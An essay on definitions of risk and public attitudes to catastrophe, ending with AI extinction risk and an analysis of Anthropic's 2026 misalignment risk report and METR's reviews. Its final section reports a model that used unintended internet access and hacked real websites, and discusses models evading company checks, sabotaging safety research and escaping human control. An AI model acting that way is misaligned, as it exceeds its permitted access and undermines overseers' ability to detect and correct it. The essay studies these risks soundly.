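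Rheinberger and Treich describe two other studies in which officials gave large accidents more weight than laypeople usually do. In one, 22 senior French administrators were strongly catastrophe averse. In the other, the Swedish public preferred to prevent frequent road accidents that kill one person. Public administrators were split, with about 40% preferring to prevent large accidents, 40% small ones, and 20% having no preference.

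This is nearly the reverse of the usual contrast, in which experts count deaths and laypeople also consider the potential for catastrophe. These officials had different jobs from the risk assessors of 1979, and they may have been thinking about the inquiry that would follow a disaster. That would fit the attitudes-and-roles view better than the view that experts and laypeople mean different things by "risk".

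### Other choices with stated figures

Rheinberger and Treich list 19 sets of results on choices involving deaths. Thirteen show catastrophe acceptance, three show aversion and three are mixed. In a 1983 study by Fischhoff, for example, at least 70% of respondents chose to gamble with lives rather than accept a sure loss, whether the death tolls were around 100 or as high as 100,000.

Some of the 13 are weaker evidence than they look. In one problem that Robin Keller and Rakesh Sarin devised, a health officer can either give 100 islanders equal doses of a scarce serum, leaving each with a 10% chance of dying, or give it all to the 50 northerners, leaving them with a 5% chance and the 50 southerners with a 15% chance. The expected number of deaths is ten under both plans. All but one of 53 respondents chose equal doses, which counts as catastrophe acceptance because the death toll varies slightly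 more under that plan, with a standard deviation of 3.00 deaths compared with 2.96. That difference is so small that respondents were almost certainly thinking about fairness.

People's answers also depend on the wording. Tversky and Kahneman told people that a disease would kill 600 Americans unless the government acted. When they described the options by the number of deaths, 78% rejected 400 certain deaths in favor of a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that all 600 would. When they described the same options by the number of lives saved, 72% chose the certain result. In a later study that gave both descriptions together, 43% chose the certain result. People with a settled view about catastrophe shouldn't change their answers this much.

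One of the clearest findings of catastrophe aversion also failed to replicate. In *Equity and Public Risk*, Hammerton, Jones-Lee and Abbott (1982) asked whether it is better for one unidentified person in a group to die for certain or for everyone in the group to face a small independent risk of death. When the group had 100 people, 100 of the 118 respondents preferred the certain death, which rules out two or more deaths. When Keller and Sarin repeated the question, 42 of 53 respondents preferred the shared risk.

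The most important exception involves nuclear power. In 2006 Kenshi Itaoka and colleagues asked people to choose between energy policies that differed in the chance of a nuclear disaster and in its death toll, which ranged from 4,000 to 20,000. Respondents considered how many people the disaster would kill but not how likely it was. By contrast, in *Experimental Evidence Against the Paradigm of Mortality Risk Aversion*, Rheinberger (2010) found that people gave no extra weight to large road accidents. The estimate of α, the exponent on the number of deaths, was 0.84, so an accident that kills six people counted about as much as 4.5 accidents that kill one.

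Nuclear power is also the hazard that best supported the different-meanings view in 1979, so a defender of that view could say that people give extra weight to some catastrophes and not others. Alternatively, Itaoka's respondents may not have believed the stated probabilities, or may have ignored them, as Sunstein's idea of probability neglect would suggest. Any of these explanations would produce much the same choices.

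### What an accident signals about the next one

Slovic, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1984), in *Modeling the Societal Impact of Fatal Accidents*, argued that no function of the number of deaths *N*, including *N*<sup>α</sup>, can capture an accident's effect on society. They distinguished the suffering of victims and their families from the public distress and political turmoil that follow. The turmoil depends partly on what people learn about future accidents, as it did after Three Mile Island.

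Such a signal can be strong. Suppose someone thinks there is a 90% chance that a new type of reactor melts down once in 10,000 years and a 10% chance that it does so once in 100 years. On average, she expects about one meltdown every 900 years. If a reactor of this type then melts down in its first year, she should become about 92% confident in the higher rate and expect about one meltdown every 110 years. She should make the same revision whether the meltdown killed 1,000 people or nobody. A train crash with a familiar cause could kill more people than the meltdown but hardly change how often she expects such crashes.

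If signals like this cause much of the public's alarm, the extra weight people give to a large disaster should largely disappear when a survey states the probabilities of future accidents, because people can then learn nothing more about those probabilities from the disaster. The main result of the choice studies fits this expectation.

### Whether people pay more to avoid dreaded deaths

People might still pay more to prevent deaths that they dread, even if they don't care how many happen at once. Among the London respondents, 30% agreed that the thought of dying in an Underground accident was worse than the thought of dying on the road, and 40% disagreed. Yet 41% preferred to prevent deaths on the Underground, while 15% preferred to prevent the same number of road deaths. By the ordinary mean, an Underground death counted 1.51 times as much as a road death. Jones-Lee and Loomes attributed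 the higher weight to control, voluntariness and responsibility. The later index reduces the ratio to 1.16.

In *Dread risks*, Chilton, Jones-Lee and colleagues (2006) tried to separate dread from people's own chance of dying. Respondents first compared unnamed accidents, knowing only how likely they were to die in each. The researchers then named the accidents. For example, a respondent might at first accept an extra 20-in-50-million risk from accident A to avoid an extra 10-in-50-million risk from accident B. If she would accept an extra 60 in 50 million from A to avoid the same risk from B once the accidents were named, the ratio has tripled from 2 to 6, so B's dread effect relative to A's is 3.

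Dread of some causes of death greatly increased the value people placed on preventing them, but a low chance of dying from those causes often canceled much of this effect. In the UK, the annual risk of dying in a car was 35 times the risk of dying in a train accident, and people seem willing to pay less to reduce a risk that is already tiny. A person can therefore dread train crashes more than car crashes without wanting to spend more on preventing each death. The study covered only quick deaths, so it doesn't show whether people would pay more to avoid a slow death, such as one from cancer.

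### Fear without a sense of scale

Research on "psychic numbing" suggests that feelings don't increase in proportion to the number of victims. Rheinberger and Treich describe a 1997 experiment by David Fetherstonehaugh and colleagues, who found that people cared less about saving a given number of lives when more lives were at risk. The researchers compared this to how people perceive light and sound, since a fixed increase is harder to notice when the starting level is high. On this account, an accident that kills 1,000 people may feel less than ten times as bad as one that kills 100, which corresponds to an α below 1 in the formula.

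Slovic helped develop both the idea that laypeople worry about catastrophic potential and the idea that additional victims barely affect their feelings. The two are compatible if fear depends heavily on the type of hazard and only weakly on the number of deaths. Suppose someone's alarm about an accident is the base-10 logarithm of its death toll, plus 3 points if it is a type she dreads. An ordinary accident that kills 1,000 people gets a 3, and a dreaded one with the same toll gets a 6. A dreaded accident that kills a million people gets only a 9, so 1,000 times as many deaths cause 1.5 times as much alarm. She will seem very concerned about catastrophe in a survey that compares reactors with cars, but numb to additional deaths in one that compares smaller and larger reactor accidents.

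People may also react differently to experiencing a disaster than to reading its death toll. In Liang, Rakow and colleagues' *The day after the disaster*, 841 participants in seven experiments made choices in a simulated world where disasters struck. They were more inclined to leave the affected region after a single large disaster than after repeated small ones, although the overall risk was the same. Someone could react this way and still tell a researcher that 30 deaths are equally bad whether they happen at once or separately. To test this explanation, researchers would need to ask the same people to rate the risk of real hazards and to choose between stated death tolls.

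### Whether extinction is uniquely bad

Most of the choice studies involve fewer than 1,000 deaths, after which society would carry on much as before. In *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) tested whether people give extra weight to irreversibility by adapting a thought experiment by the philosopher Derek Parfit. Participants considered three outcomes, without having to estimate any probabilities: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that immediately kills 80% of the world's population, and one that kills 100%.

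Respondents who ranked no catastrophe as best, 80% of people dying as worse, and 100% dying as worst then said which difference was greater, the one between the first two outcomes or the one between the last two. Choosing the second difference treats extinction as uniquely bad, because only extinction rules out recovery. Other respondents read different versions, including one about zebras and one in which the catastrophe made people sterile instead of killing them.

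| Version | UK: extinction uniquely bad | US: extinction uniquely bad |
|---|---|---|
| No further information | 23% | 19% |
| Zebras instead of people | 44% | 35% |
| Sterility instead of death | 47% | 29% |
| Reminder to consider the long-term future | 50% | 39% |
| Survivors' descendants have a very long and much better future | 77% | 67% |

The reminder was that humanity could recover from the smaller catastrophe and have a long future, but would have no future if everyone died. Most people presumably knew this already, so the reminder probably worked mainly by drawing their attention to it, though some may have guessed which answer the researchers wanted. The last version added new information about how good the future would be, and far more people then considered extinction uniquely bad. Their judgments therefore depended on what they thought humanity would lose, not just on how many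 people would die.

The test also detects only strong opinions about extinction. The first catastrophe kills 80% of humanity, and extinction kills only another 20%. A person who counts all deaths equally would call the second difference greater only if they thought losing humanity's future was worse than the deaths of 60% of the population. Someone who thought it was as bad as half the population dying would still choose the first difference. The 23% therefore understates how many people give irreversibility some extra weight.

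Schubert and colleagues also surveyed people who considered reducing the risk of human extinction their most important cause. Of those who gave the expected ranking, 86% judged extinction uniquely bad without any reminder. The respondents had chosen the cause themselves, partly through a movement whose members often discuss this argument, so they don't represent experts on any particular hazard. But their answers suggest that people who work on extinction risks may give irreversibility more weight than the public does.

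In *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026) found that people give preventing extinction low priority even though they don't think extinction is nearly impossible. In two US samples, the median estimate of its probability within 100 years was 5%, which implies about 400 million expected deaths in a population of 8 billion. One of those samples ranked preventing extinction sixth among eight priorities, below healthcare and education but above reducing car crashes. In the other, the median respondent said that extinction would have to be 30% likely for preventing it to be the top priority.

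In another experiment, some respondents first said how likely a disaster that killed everyone in a city of one million would have to be before preventing it became the top priority. Answering this question first lowered the median probability at which they would make preventing extinction the top priority from 20% to 9.5%, but didn't significantly change how they ranked extinction against other issues. Ten to fifteen minutes of training in expected value didn't raise the priority they gave extinction either. These results fit psychic numbing, although people may also have thought that money spent on healthcare would do more good.

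### How much of the weight survives

When people know the figures, they give very little extra weight to deaths in large accidents of ordinary kinds. In the British rail studies, estimates of the extra weight per death ranged from below zero to about 18%. A difference that small could not have put nuclear power at the top of the 1979 rankings. To rank nuclear power above driving, someone who expected reactors to cause 4,000 deaths a year, compared with 50,000 on the roads, would have to count each nuclear death more than 12 times as heavily as a road death. Beliefs about how often disasters happen, and feelings about nuclear power in particular, are more likely explanations.

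The choice studies are weaker evidence about what people mean by "risk", because they asked which outcome was worse or which deaths to prevent. A person could call hazard B riskier because it might kill a million people, and still want the government to spend the same amount per expected death prevented on both hazards.

Some laypeople do give extra weight to irreversibility. About a fifth judge extinction uniquely bad when told only the death tolls, and between two fifths and a half do so when a researcher reminds them of the future that humanity would lose.

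## Which definition of risk suits rare catastrophes such as an AI disaster

Suppose advanced AI has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of killing all 8 billion people, or about 1% over a century. It kills nobody in a typical year, so anyone who ranks hazards by the deaths they have caused so far will put it below those that kill some people every year, such as power mowers. But its expected annual fatalities are 800,000 (0.0001 × 8 billion), about two thirds of the roughly 1.2 million road deaths the World Health Organization estimates worldwide each year.

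A risk assessor who counts only expected deaths should therefore rank this hazard among the worst in the world. The definition that Slovic's group attributed to experts captures the hazard, although past death counts miss it. An expert who defines risk that way and still calls AI a small risk presumably thinks the chance of disaster is far below 1 in 10,000. For AI, then, the estimated probability may matter more than the definition, and estimates vary a lot. The median answers of AI researchers and the Harvard audience to nearly the same question about extinction differed tenfold.

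The definition matters more if the probability is tiny. If the same disaster has a 1 in a billion chance of happening each year, the expected toll is only 8 deaths a year. The table compares both versions of the disaster with a steady hazard that kills 1,000 people every year, one at a time.

| Yearly measure | Steady hazard | AI disaster, 1 in 10,000 | AI disaster, 1 in a billion |
|---|---|---|---|
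| Typical-year deaths | 1,000 | 0 | 0 |
| Expected annual fatalities | 1,000 | 800,000 | 8 |
| Chance that one event kills at least a million people | 0 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in a billion |
| Expected value of each event's deaths raised to the power 1.2 | 1,000 | 76.5 million | 765 |
| The same with the power 1.3 | 1,000 | 748 million | 7,480 |
| Expected lives lost, if extinction also costs 10 quadrillion future lives | 1,000 | 1 trillion | 10 million |

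If the catastrophe has a 1 in 10,000 chance of happening, only one of the six measures, deaths in a typical year, ranks the steady hazard as the greater risk. If the chance is 1 in a billion, three of the six do, and raising an exponent from 1.2 to 1.3 is enough to reverse the order of the two hazards.

### Thresholds and frequency–number curves

One alternative to expected deaths is the probability that deaths reach a chosen threshold *T*, P(deaths ≥ *T*). Forecasting tournaments use this measure, as did the Delphi panel, which set *T* at one million. It suits rare catastrophes because forecasters don't have to guess whether a disaster would kill 2 million people or 2 billion.

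The main objection is to that same convenience. Banks use a similar measure called value at risk, the loss that a portfolio should exceed only, say, 1% of the time. Philippe Artzner and colleagues pointed out in 1999 that a bank can sometimes lower this figure by splitting its portfolio. Splitting a hazard can likewise lower the chance of a disaster above a given death toll. Suppose an accident at a chemical plant could kill 1.2 million people. The owner replaces it with two plants half the size in different cities, each able to kill at most 600,000 and as likely to have an accident as the old one. The chance of a single accident killing a million falls to zero, but expected deaths stay the same.

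A frequency–number curve covers every threshold, so nobody has to choose one. For each number *N*, the curve gives *F*(*N*), the yearly frequency of accidents that kill *N* or more people. An accident that kills five people counts once in each of *F*(1) through *F*(5), so adding up *F*(*N*) for every *N* gives expected annual fatalities. The AI disaster's curve is a flat line at 1 in 10,000 from 1 death to 8 billion.

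Regulators can compare a curve with a limit. The Netherlands has used the limit *F*(*N*) = 0.001/*N*² for hazardous industrial sites, which allows an accident with at least 10 deaths at most once in 100,000 years, and one with at least 100 deaths at most once in 10 million years. Accidents with ten times as many deaths must be 100 times rarer, so the limit is stricter about large accidents than expected deaths alone would justify.

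Andrew Evans and Neville Verlander argued in 1997 that limits like this produce inconsistent decisions. Suppose the only possible accident at one site kills exactly ten people and happens 1.1 times in 100,000 years. That site breaks the Dutch limit. A second site, where accidents can kill anywhere from 10 to 1,000 people, passes because it stays just under the limit for every number of deaths. Yet its expected deaths are about 1.8 times as high, and its worst accident is 100 times as deadly.

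Dutch regulators did not design their formula with human extinction in mind, and it gives absurd results at that scale. For 8 billion deaths, it allows one disaster every 64 billion trillion years. Nobody could show that a new technology meets that standard, so the rule would forbid any technology that could conceivably cause extinction.

### Giving large disasters extra weight

Analysts can build the same concern into a single number by averaging *N*<sup>α</sup> over all the possible accidents, with α above 1:

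risk = *p*₁*N*₁<sup>α</sup> + *p*₂*N*₂<sup>α</sup> + …

The usual reason for giving extra weight to deaths that happen together is that a society can absorb scattered deaths but may collapse if it loses too many people at once. The transport studies showed that most people don't give ordinary accidents this extra weight, but that doesn't necessarily settle how to weight a disaster that kills a large share of humanity.

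A more serious difficulty is that the formula can rank a hazard as better even when it is more likely to kill each person. With α at 1.2, a 1 in 10,000 yearly chance of the AI disaster is as bad as 76.5 million separate deaths a year. Someone who uses the formula should therefore accept 70 million random deaths every year, one by one, to avoid the AI risk. Each person's yearly chance of dying would rise from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 114, so almost everybody would have reason to object.

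A defender who replied that the trade is worth making because humanity would survive it would be valuing survival, which an exponent measures poorly. The formula gives a death in a disaster that kills 7 billion people almost the same weight as a death in one that kills all 8 billion, although only the larger disaster rules out recovery.

To use the formula, an analyst must also decide what counts as one event. If AI systems gradually took over farms, power grids and armies, and people died in large numbers over 30 years, the analyst could count one disaster or thousands. The choice doesn't affect expected deaths, but it can change the result enormously when the formula includes an exponent.

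### Descriptions instead of a single number

Stanley Kaplan and John Garrick, two engineers who worked on nuclear safety, thought risk should not be reduced to a single number. In *On the Quantitative Definition of Risk* (1981), they defined risk as the answers to three questions: what can go wrong, how likely is it, and what are the consequences? Formally, risk is a set of triplets ⟨*s*, *p*, *x*⟩, each containing a scenario, its probability and its damage. They rejected "probability times consequence" because it can give a rare catastrophe and a frequent small accident the same value.

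For AI, the list might include ⟨terrorists use AI to design a virus, 1 in 1,000, 10 million deaths⟩ and ⟨AI systems escape human control, 1 in 10,000, 8 billion deaths⟩. These contribute 10,000 and 800,000 expected deaths a year. Reporting only the total of 810,000 would hide that the two scenarios need very different precautions.

Nobody can complete the list. Hansson says of reactors that there is no method for identifying every chain of events that could lead to a major accident. People are also bad at allowing for what is missing. In the experiment on why cars fail to start, one group should have raised its figure for "all other problems" from about 8% to 47%, but Slovic and colleagues found that it only doubled. An analyst who adds an "everything else" row to a list of AI disasters may well make the same mistake. A list also doesn't rank anything, so a government deciding whether AI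 deserves more money than pandemics still has to turn two lists into something it can compare.

Other definitions are based on uncertainty. In 2009 Terje Aven and Ortwin Renn defined risk as uncertainty about, and severity of, the consequences of an activity for something that people value. Probability is then only one way to express the uncertainty, and a full description of a risk also covers the knowledge behind the probability. This is attractive for AI because two analysts could both estimate the chance of disaster at 1 in 10,000, one after studying thousands of similar machines and the other after thinking about it for an afternoon. Expected deaths are 800,000 in both cases, but a government would be unwise to treat the two estimates alike. Hansson uses the term "tuxedo syndrome" for treating decisions about technology like roulette, where the probabilities are known.

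It is unclear how such a definition would rank two hazards when one is better understood and the other is deadlier. Taken literally, it also has an odd consequence. Hansson remarks that if we knew for certain that a factory would explode, we would have no reason to call the explosion a risk. By that reasoning, a hazard that kills exactly 100 people every year carries hardly any risk beyond the uncertainty about which 100 people will die.

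### Counting future generations

The death counts so far include only the 8 billion people now alive. In 2013 the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined an existential risk as one that threatens to end Earth-originating intelligent life prematurely, or to destroy its potential permanently and drastically. If *p* is the yearly probability of extinction, *N* the number of people alive and *L* the number who would otherwise have lived later, the expected loss is *p*(*N* + *L*). Bostrom suggested that *L* could easily be 10<sup>16</sup>, or 10 quadrillion, if a billion people at a time lived on Earth for another billion years. If the yearly probability of the AI disaster is 1 in a billion, the expected loss is then about 10 million lives a year instead of 8.

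The definition also includes disasters in which few people die. If AI systems took permanent control of the world and kept humans alive with no say in their future, expected deaths might be close to zero, but few people would call the risk small. Kestin and Soares's question about "permanent and severe disempowerment" was an attempt to include such outcomes.

Some philosophers think *L* should not be added at all. They hold that an outcome can be bad only for someone who exists at some point, so people who are never born lose nothing. A reader who agrees would go back to 8 billion, perhaps adding something for what living people lose when they have no descendants.

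David Thorstad has a different objection. He accepts that future people count but doubts that there will be so many. If humanity faces a 1% chance of extinction in every century, from all causes, it will last about 100 more centuries on average. With 10 billion people born per century, *L* is about 1 trillion, 10,000 times smaller than Bostrom's figure. The expected loss from the 1 in a billion disaster is then about 1,000 lives a year, the same as from the steady hazard. So a large value for *L* depends on humanity soon becoming much safer and staying that way. That is possible, but it is a forecast about the next billion years, and small changes to it can alter the expected loss more than anything we learn about AI.

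### What a calculated 1 in a billion is worth

A probability of 1 in a billion can't come from experience, so it has to come from an argument, and arguments can be wrong. Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg explored the consequences in *Probing the Improbable* (2010), using the safety of particle colliders as their main example. If *X* is the disaster and *A* means that the argument is sound, then

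P(*X*) = P(*X* | *A*) P(*A*) + P(*X* | not *A*) P(not *A*)

Suppose the calculation gives an annual chance of disaster of 1 in a billion, but there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that it contains a serious mistake. If it does, the chance of disaster is 1 in 10,000. The possibility of a mistake then adds 0.001 × 0.0001, or 1 in 10 million, which is 100 times the calculated figure. Expected annual fatalities rise from 8 to about 808. Almost all of the risk comes from the chance that the analysts made a mistake, and making the calculation more precise would not reduce that chance.

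The chance of a serious mistake is probably higher than 1 in 1,000. When people gave odds of at least a million to one that they had picked the more common of two causes of death, Slovic and colleagues found they were right only 90% of the time. When people gave a range that they thought had a 98% chance of containing some quantity, the true value fell outside it in 20% to 50% of cases. Many of these people were laypeople guessing, but engineers have also been overconfident. About 1 in 300 new dams failed when the reservoir was first filled, and engineers did not usually calculate a failure probability. After the Teton Dam in Idaho collapsed in 1976, a congressional committee blamed engineers who had been certain they had solved the dam's problems.

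Hansson gives an example of how such a mistake can happen. An accident occurs only if two safety valves both fail, and each has a 1 in 500 chance of failing in a year. Multiplying the two gives 1 in 250,000. (The article mistakenly prints 1 in 25,000.) But the multiplication is valid only if the failures are independent, and bad maintenance or extreme heat could disable both valves. If a tenth of failures have a cause that affects both, the chance of an accident is about 1 in 5,000, or 50 times higher.

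Ord and colleagues' argument doesn't show that the true probability is high. Someone still has to estimate the chance of disaster if the calculation is wrong, and that could also be tiny. If it were below 1 in a million, a 1 in 1,000 chance of a mistake would at most double the original estimate of 1 in a billion. The argument also matters much less when the calculated probability is larger. If the calculated yearly chance of an AI disaster were 1 in 10,000, and the chance given a mistake were 1 in 100, the same 1 in 1,000 chance of a mistake would raise the estimate by only about a tenth.

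Nobody has made calculations for AI like the ones physicists made for colliders. Estimates of the chance of an AI disaster are mostly judgments, and they are so uncertain that a figure like 1 in a billion would be very hard to defend.

### Fat tails

Estimates of how bad a disaster could be have a similar weakness. Suppose a hazard causes one accident a year, and the chance that it kills more than *N* people is 1/√*N*. Half of these accidents kill four people or fewer. Yet the probability of very large tolls falls so slowly (an extreme "fat tail") that expected deaths would be infinite with no upper limit on the toll. With a limit of 8 billion, expected deaths are about 179,000 a year, but the average over a typical 50-year record would be only about 170. If the chance were 1/*N*² instead, expected deaths would be about 2 a year.

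The economist Martin Weitzman made fat tails central to the debate about climate policy. In a 2009 article, he argued that scientists cannot rule out extreme warming because they have too little data on how strongly the climate responds to carbon dioxide, so the distribution of possible damage keeps a fat tail. If the harm from each further loss also grows without limit as people approach ruin, then the expected loss is infinite and society should pay almost anything to avoid it. Weitzman wanted economists to admit that their cost–benefit results depend heavily on how they treat extreme outcomes they know very little about. He did not recommend spending everything.

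William Nordhaus, another climate economist, replied that the infinite loss depends on special assumptions. It disappears if the tail is somewhat thinner, or if there is a limit to how bad ruin can be. By the same reasoning, we should spend without limit on any remote threat to human survival, such as an asteroid, and people plainly don't think that way. Nordhaus added that governments can learn as they go and cut emissions faster if the news is bad.

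How far this reply applies to AI depends on which definition one uses. If only living people count, the loss can't exceed 8 billion deaths, so expected deaths can't be infinite. That figure can still depend heavily on the limit, since lowering the limit from 8 billion to 8 million in the example above would cut expected deaths from 179,000 to about 5,700. If future generations count, the limit is far higher and much less certain, and Weitzman's worry applies again. Nordhaus's point about learning is also weaker for AI than for the climate, because temperatures rise over decades, while an AI system that could defeat human control might leave no time for a second attempt.

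### The case for expected deaths

Other measures share these problems. Every measure in the opening table except typical-year deaths needs a probability, so an unreliable probability makes the rest unreliable too. But if a hazard threatens everyone equally, expected deaths divided by the population is each person's chance of dying, so a government that minimizes expected deaths also minimizes the danger to each citizen. A government that uses another formula will sometimes have to tell people that it has made them less safe to avoid a pattern of deaths it dislikes.

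Hansson objects on grounds of fairness. It makes a moral difference whether people expose themselves or others to danger in order to get rich, even if the expected deaths are identical. That seems right, and it applies to AI, because a few companies make the decisions and everyone else bears much of the danger. This is a reason to consider fairness as well as expected deaths when judging a technology, but it doesn't show that expected deaths are a bad measure of the size of the danger.

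A well-known weakness of expected value is that tiny, speculative probabilities can dominate it. A stranger might claim that, unless you hand over your wallet, a machine will wipe out humanity and its 10<sup>16</sup> future members. If the story has a one-in-a-trillion chance of being true, handing over the wallet saves 10,000 lives in expectation. Counting only people alive today reduces the figure to 0.008, which makes the measure much harder to exploit, though an equally implausible story about a large enough loss would still work.

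Hansson describes a 1969 letter in *Nature* warning that polywater, a supposed new form of water, might turn all the natural water on Earth into polywater and end life. Researchers soon showed that polywater does not exist. If they had heeded the warning, they would never have tried to repeat the experiments and might still be afraid of it.

Hansson doesn't think probability theory can tell us when to take an unknown danger seriously, and offers four informal criteria. The first is that the danger is greater if we act than if we don't. A new bridge between Sweden and Denmark might somehow cause a nuclear war, but not building it might too, so the two possibilities cancel out. The other criteria are that the technology is new, that its effects have no clear limits in space or time, and that it interferes with a complex system that might not recover.

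Advanced AI fits these criteria better than polywater or the bridge does. It is new, people can copy it anywhere, and it could change the economy and government in ways that are hard to undo. The criterion about acting and not acting is the most debatable, because some people think AI will help prevent other disasters. The criteria are a good reason to attempt an estimate, but they don't determine whether the probability is 1 in 10 or 1 in a million.

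Expected deaths are probably the best starting point for rare catastrophes, as long as the average covers possible catastrophic years as well as ordinary ones. For AI, an assessor should also report the probability that humanity never recovers, since people disagree so much about how to value that outcome. Readers can then give extinction a different weight without redoing the assessment. The assessor should also explain where the probabilities came from.

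### Who chooses the weights

Summarizing a technology's risk requires choosing which harms to count. In 1984, Fischhoff, Watson and Hope designed a framework to make that choice explicit. It scores each technology on several kinds of harm, weights each kind, and adds up the results. They applied it to six competing energy technologies and found that which one was riskiest depended on the definition of risk.

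An example with invented numbers shows how the order can change.

| Kind of harm (scored 0–100) | Coal | Nuclear | Weights set by a statistician | Weights set by a worried neighbor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected deaths | 80 | 5 | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| Deaths in the worst accident | 10 | 90 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Harm to future generations | 40 | 60 | 0.1 | 0.2 |

With the statistician's weights, coal scores 0.8 × 80 + 0.1 × 10 + 0.1 × 40 = 69 and nuclear scores 19. With the neighbor's weights, coal scores 37 and nuclear 58.5. The two people agree about every fact in the table, but their different weights reverse the ranking. This is why Fischhoff, Watson and Hope called defining risk a political act. Whoever sets the weights largely decides which power station to build, though the weights may appear only in an appendix that few people read.

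Even counting deaths requires choosing a measure. Between 1950 and 1970, American coal mines became much safer in accidental deaths per ton of coal, but slightly more dangerous in deaths per employee (Slovic 1997, *The Risk Game*). A government that needs a certain amount of coal may prefer to count deaths per ton, while a union leader may prefer deaths per employee. Slovic goes further than the 1984 article and calls defining risk "an exercise in power". He concludes that the public should take part in choosing the definition, and that no single list of characteristics suits every decision.

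Some definitions of risk can still be better than others. A mining company that switched to measuring risk by deaths per ton only after deaths per employee had risen would deserve suspicion. People can argue openly about how to weight different harms, and notice when a proposed definition leaves out the harm that worries them most.

### What Anthropic meant by "low"

On August 14, 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of the catastrophic risks from the AI models it had as of July 15, including one it did not plan to release. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the company rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low", up from "very low" in February. Misalignment here roughly means that a model's internal processing pushes it toward behavior that a fully informed, reasonable person would find unethical,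 illegal or clearly objectionable.

Anthropic did define risk, and it chose an expected value. Zvi Mowshowitz, who blogs as thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, summarizes the definition as the total expected catastrophic harm from misaligned processing that nobody prevents. Anthropic divides this into several types of misalignment and breaks each one down as

risk = probability that it occurs × expected harm if it occurs × share of the harm that nobody prevents

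This formula requires three numbers, but the eight claims in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) are expressed in words. According to the report, expected harm from known misalignment is "low", unknown severe misalignment across many situations is "very unlikely", and people are "somewhat likely" to limit the harm if such misalignment exists anyway. Combining these ratings gives only another verbal rating, so readers can't tell whether Anthropic expects 8 deaths or 8,000.

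That gap matters because the possible harm is so large. In an earlier description of this threat, Anthropic said it was concerned that current models could greatly increase the likelihood of major harms from more powerful future systems, for example by sabotaging safety research. Suppose the July models added a 1-in-a-million chance of a disaster that kills 8 billion people. Most people would call that probability low, even though it amounts to 8,000 expected deaths, which few would call a low toll for one company's products.

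In February, Anthropic had called the corresponding risk from its Claude Opus 4.6 model "very low but not negligible". According to Mowshowitz, the claims in the August assessment again supported "very low", but Anthropic chose "low" because it had become less certain. That choice fits a definition of risk based on uncertainty. It also fits Anthropic's own definition, because doubts about an argument that a risk is very small usually raise the expected harm, as Ord and colleagues showed.

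Much of Anthropic's argument depends on its claim that the models are unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities", meaning an ability to evade the checks the company relies on. Anthropic accepts that many of its other claims would fail if this one were false. If there is a 5% chance that it is false, and the models would then raise the probability of catastrophe by 1 in 10,000, the overall increase is 1 in 200,000, or 40,000 expected deaths, however strong the rest of the argument is. thezvi doubts that Anthropic would notice a problem. In one evaluation, a model had unintended internet access 141,006 times and hacked real websites in three incidents, and the company found out only through a later review.

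METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, reviewed the assessment. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed in October that the risk was probably low, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They put less trust in Anthropic's safeguards and training, and called its report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They also doubted that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. METR and Anthropic therefore both called the risk low but disagreed about how much evidence there was for this, which the rating alone doesn't show. The review was fairly brief and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have blocked publication but made no redactions.

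A threshold can give a different impression from an overall rating. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), a further review from November, looked at the danger from AI that speeds up AI research. METR again agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought they might plausibly have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold already. These judgments can both be true because an early warning is only useful if it comes before the danger becomes serious.

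The rating also covers only the models that Anthropic had in July. *Anthropic Researcher Says There’s 10% Chance of AI Killing ‘All Humans’* (Maxwell, 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, a researcher at the company, described current risks as low but put the chance that AI kills everyone within ten years at 10% without proper safeguards. That implies 800 million expected deaths, an average of 80 million a year, which is 100 times the figure in the example that opened this section. Hubinger's two views are consistent because they are about different systems, but the public would get a very different impression from hearing only one of them.

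The risk from a company's AI models can similarly be measured as the total risk they pose or as the risk they add, given that competitors are building similar ones. Anthropic considers both. If five companies are about to release equally dangerous systems, each can truthfully say that withdrawing its own would make little difference, much as a mine owner could truthfully cite deaths per ton.

Anthropic could make its rating much easier to interpret by giving a range for how much its models raise the probability of a defined catastrophe. The range might be very wide, perhaps from 1 in 10 million to 1 in 10,000. For a disaster that kills everyone, that means between 800 and 800,000 expected deaths. Readers could then decide for themselves whether to call the risk low.
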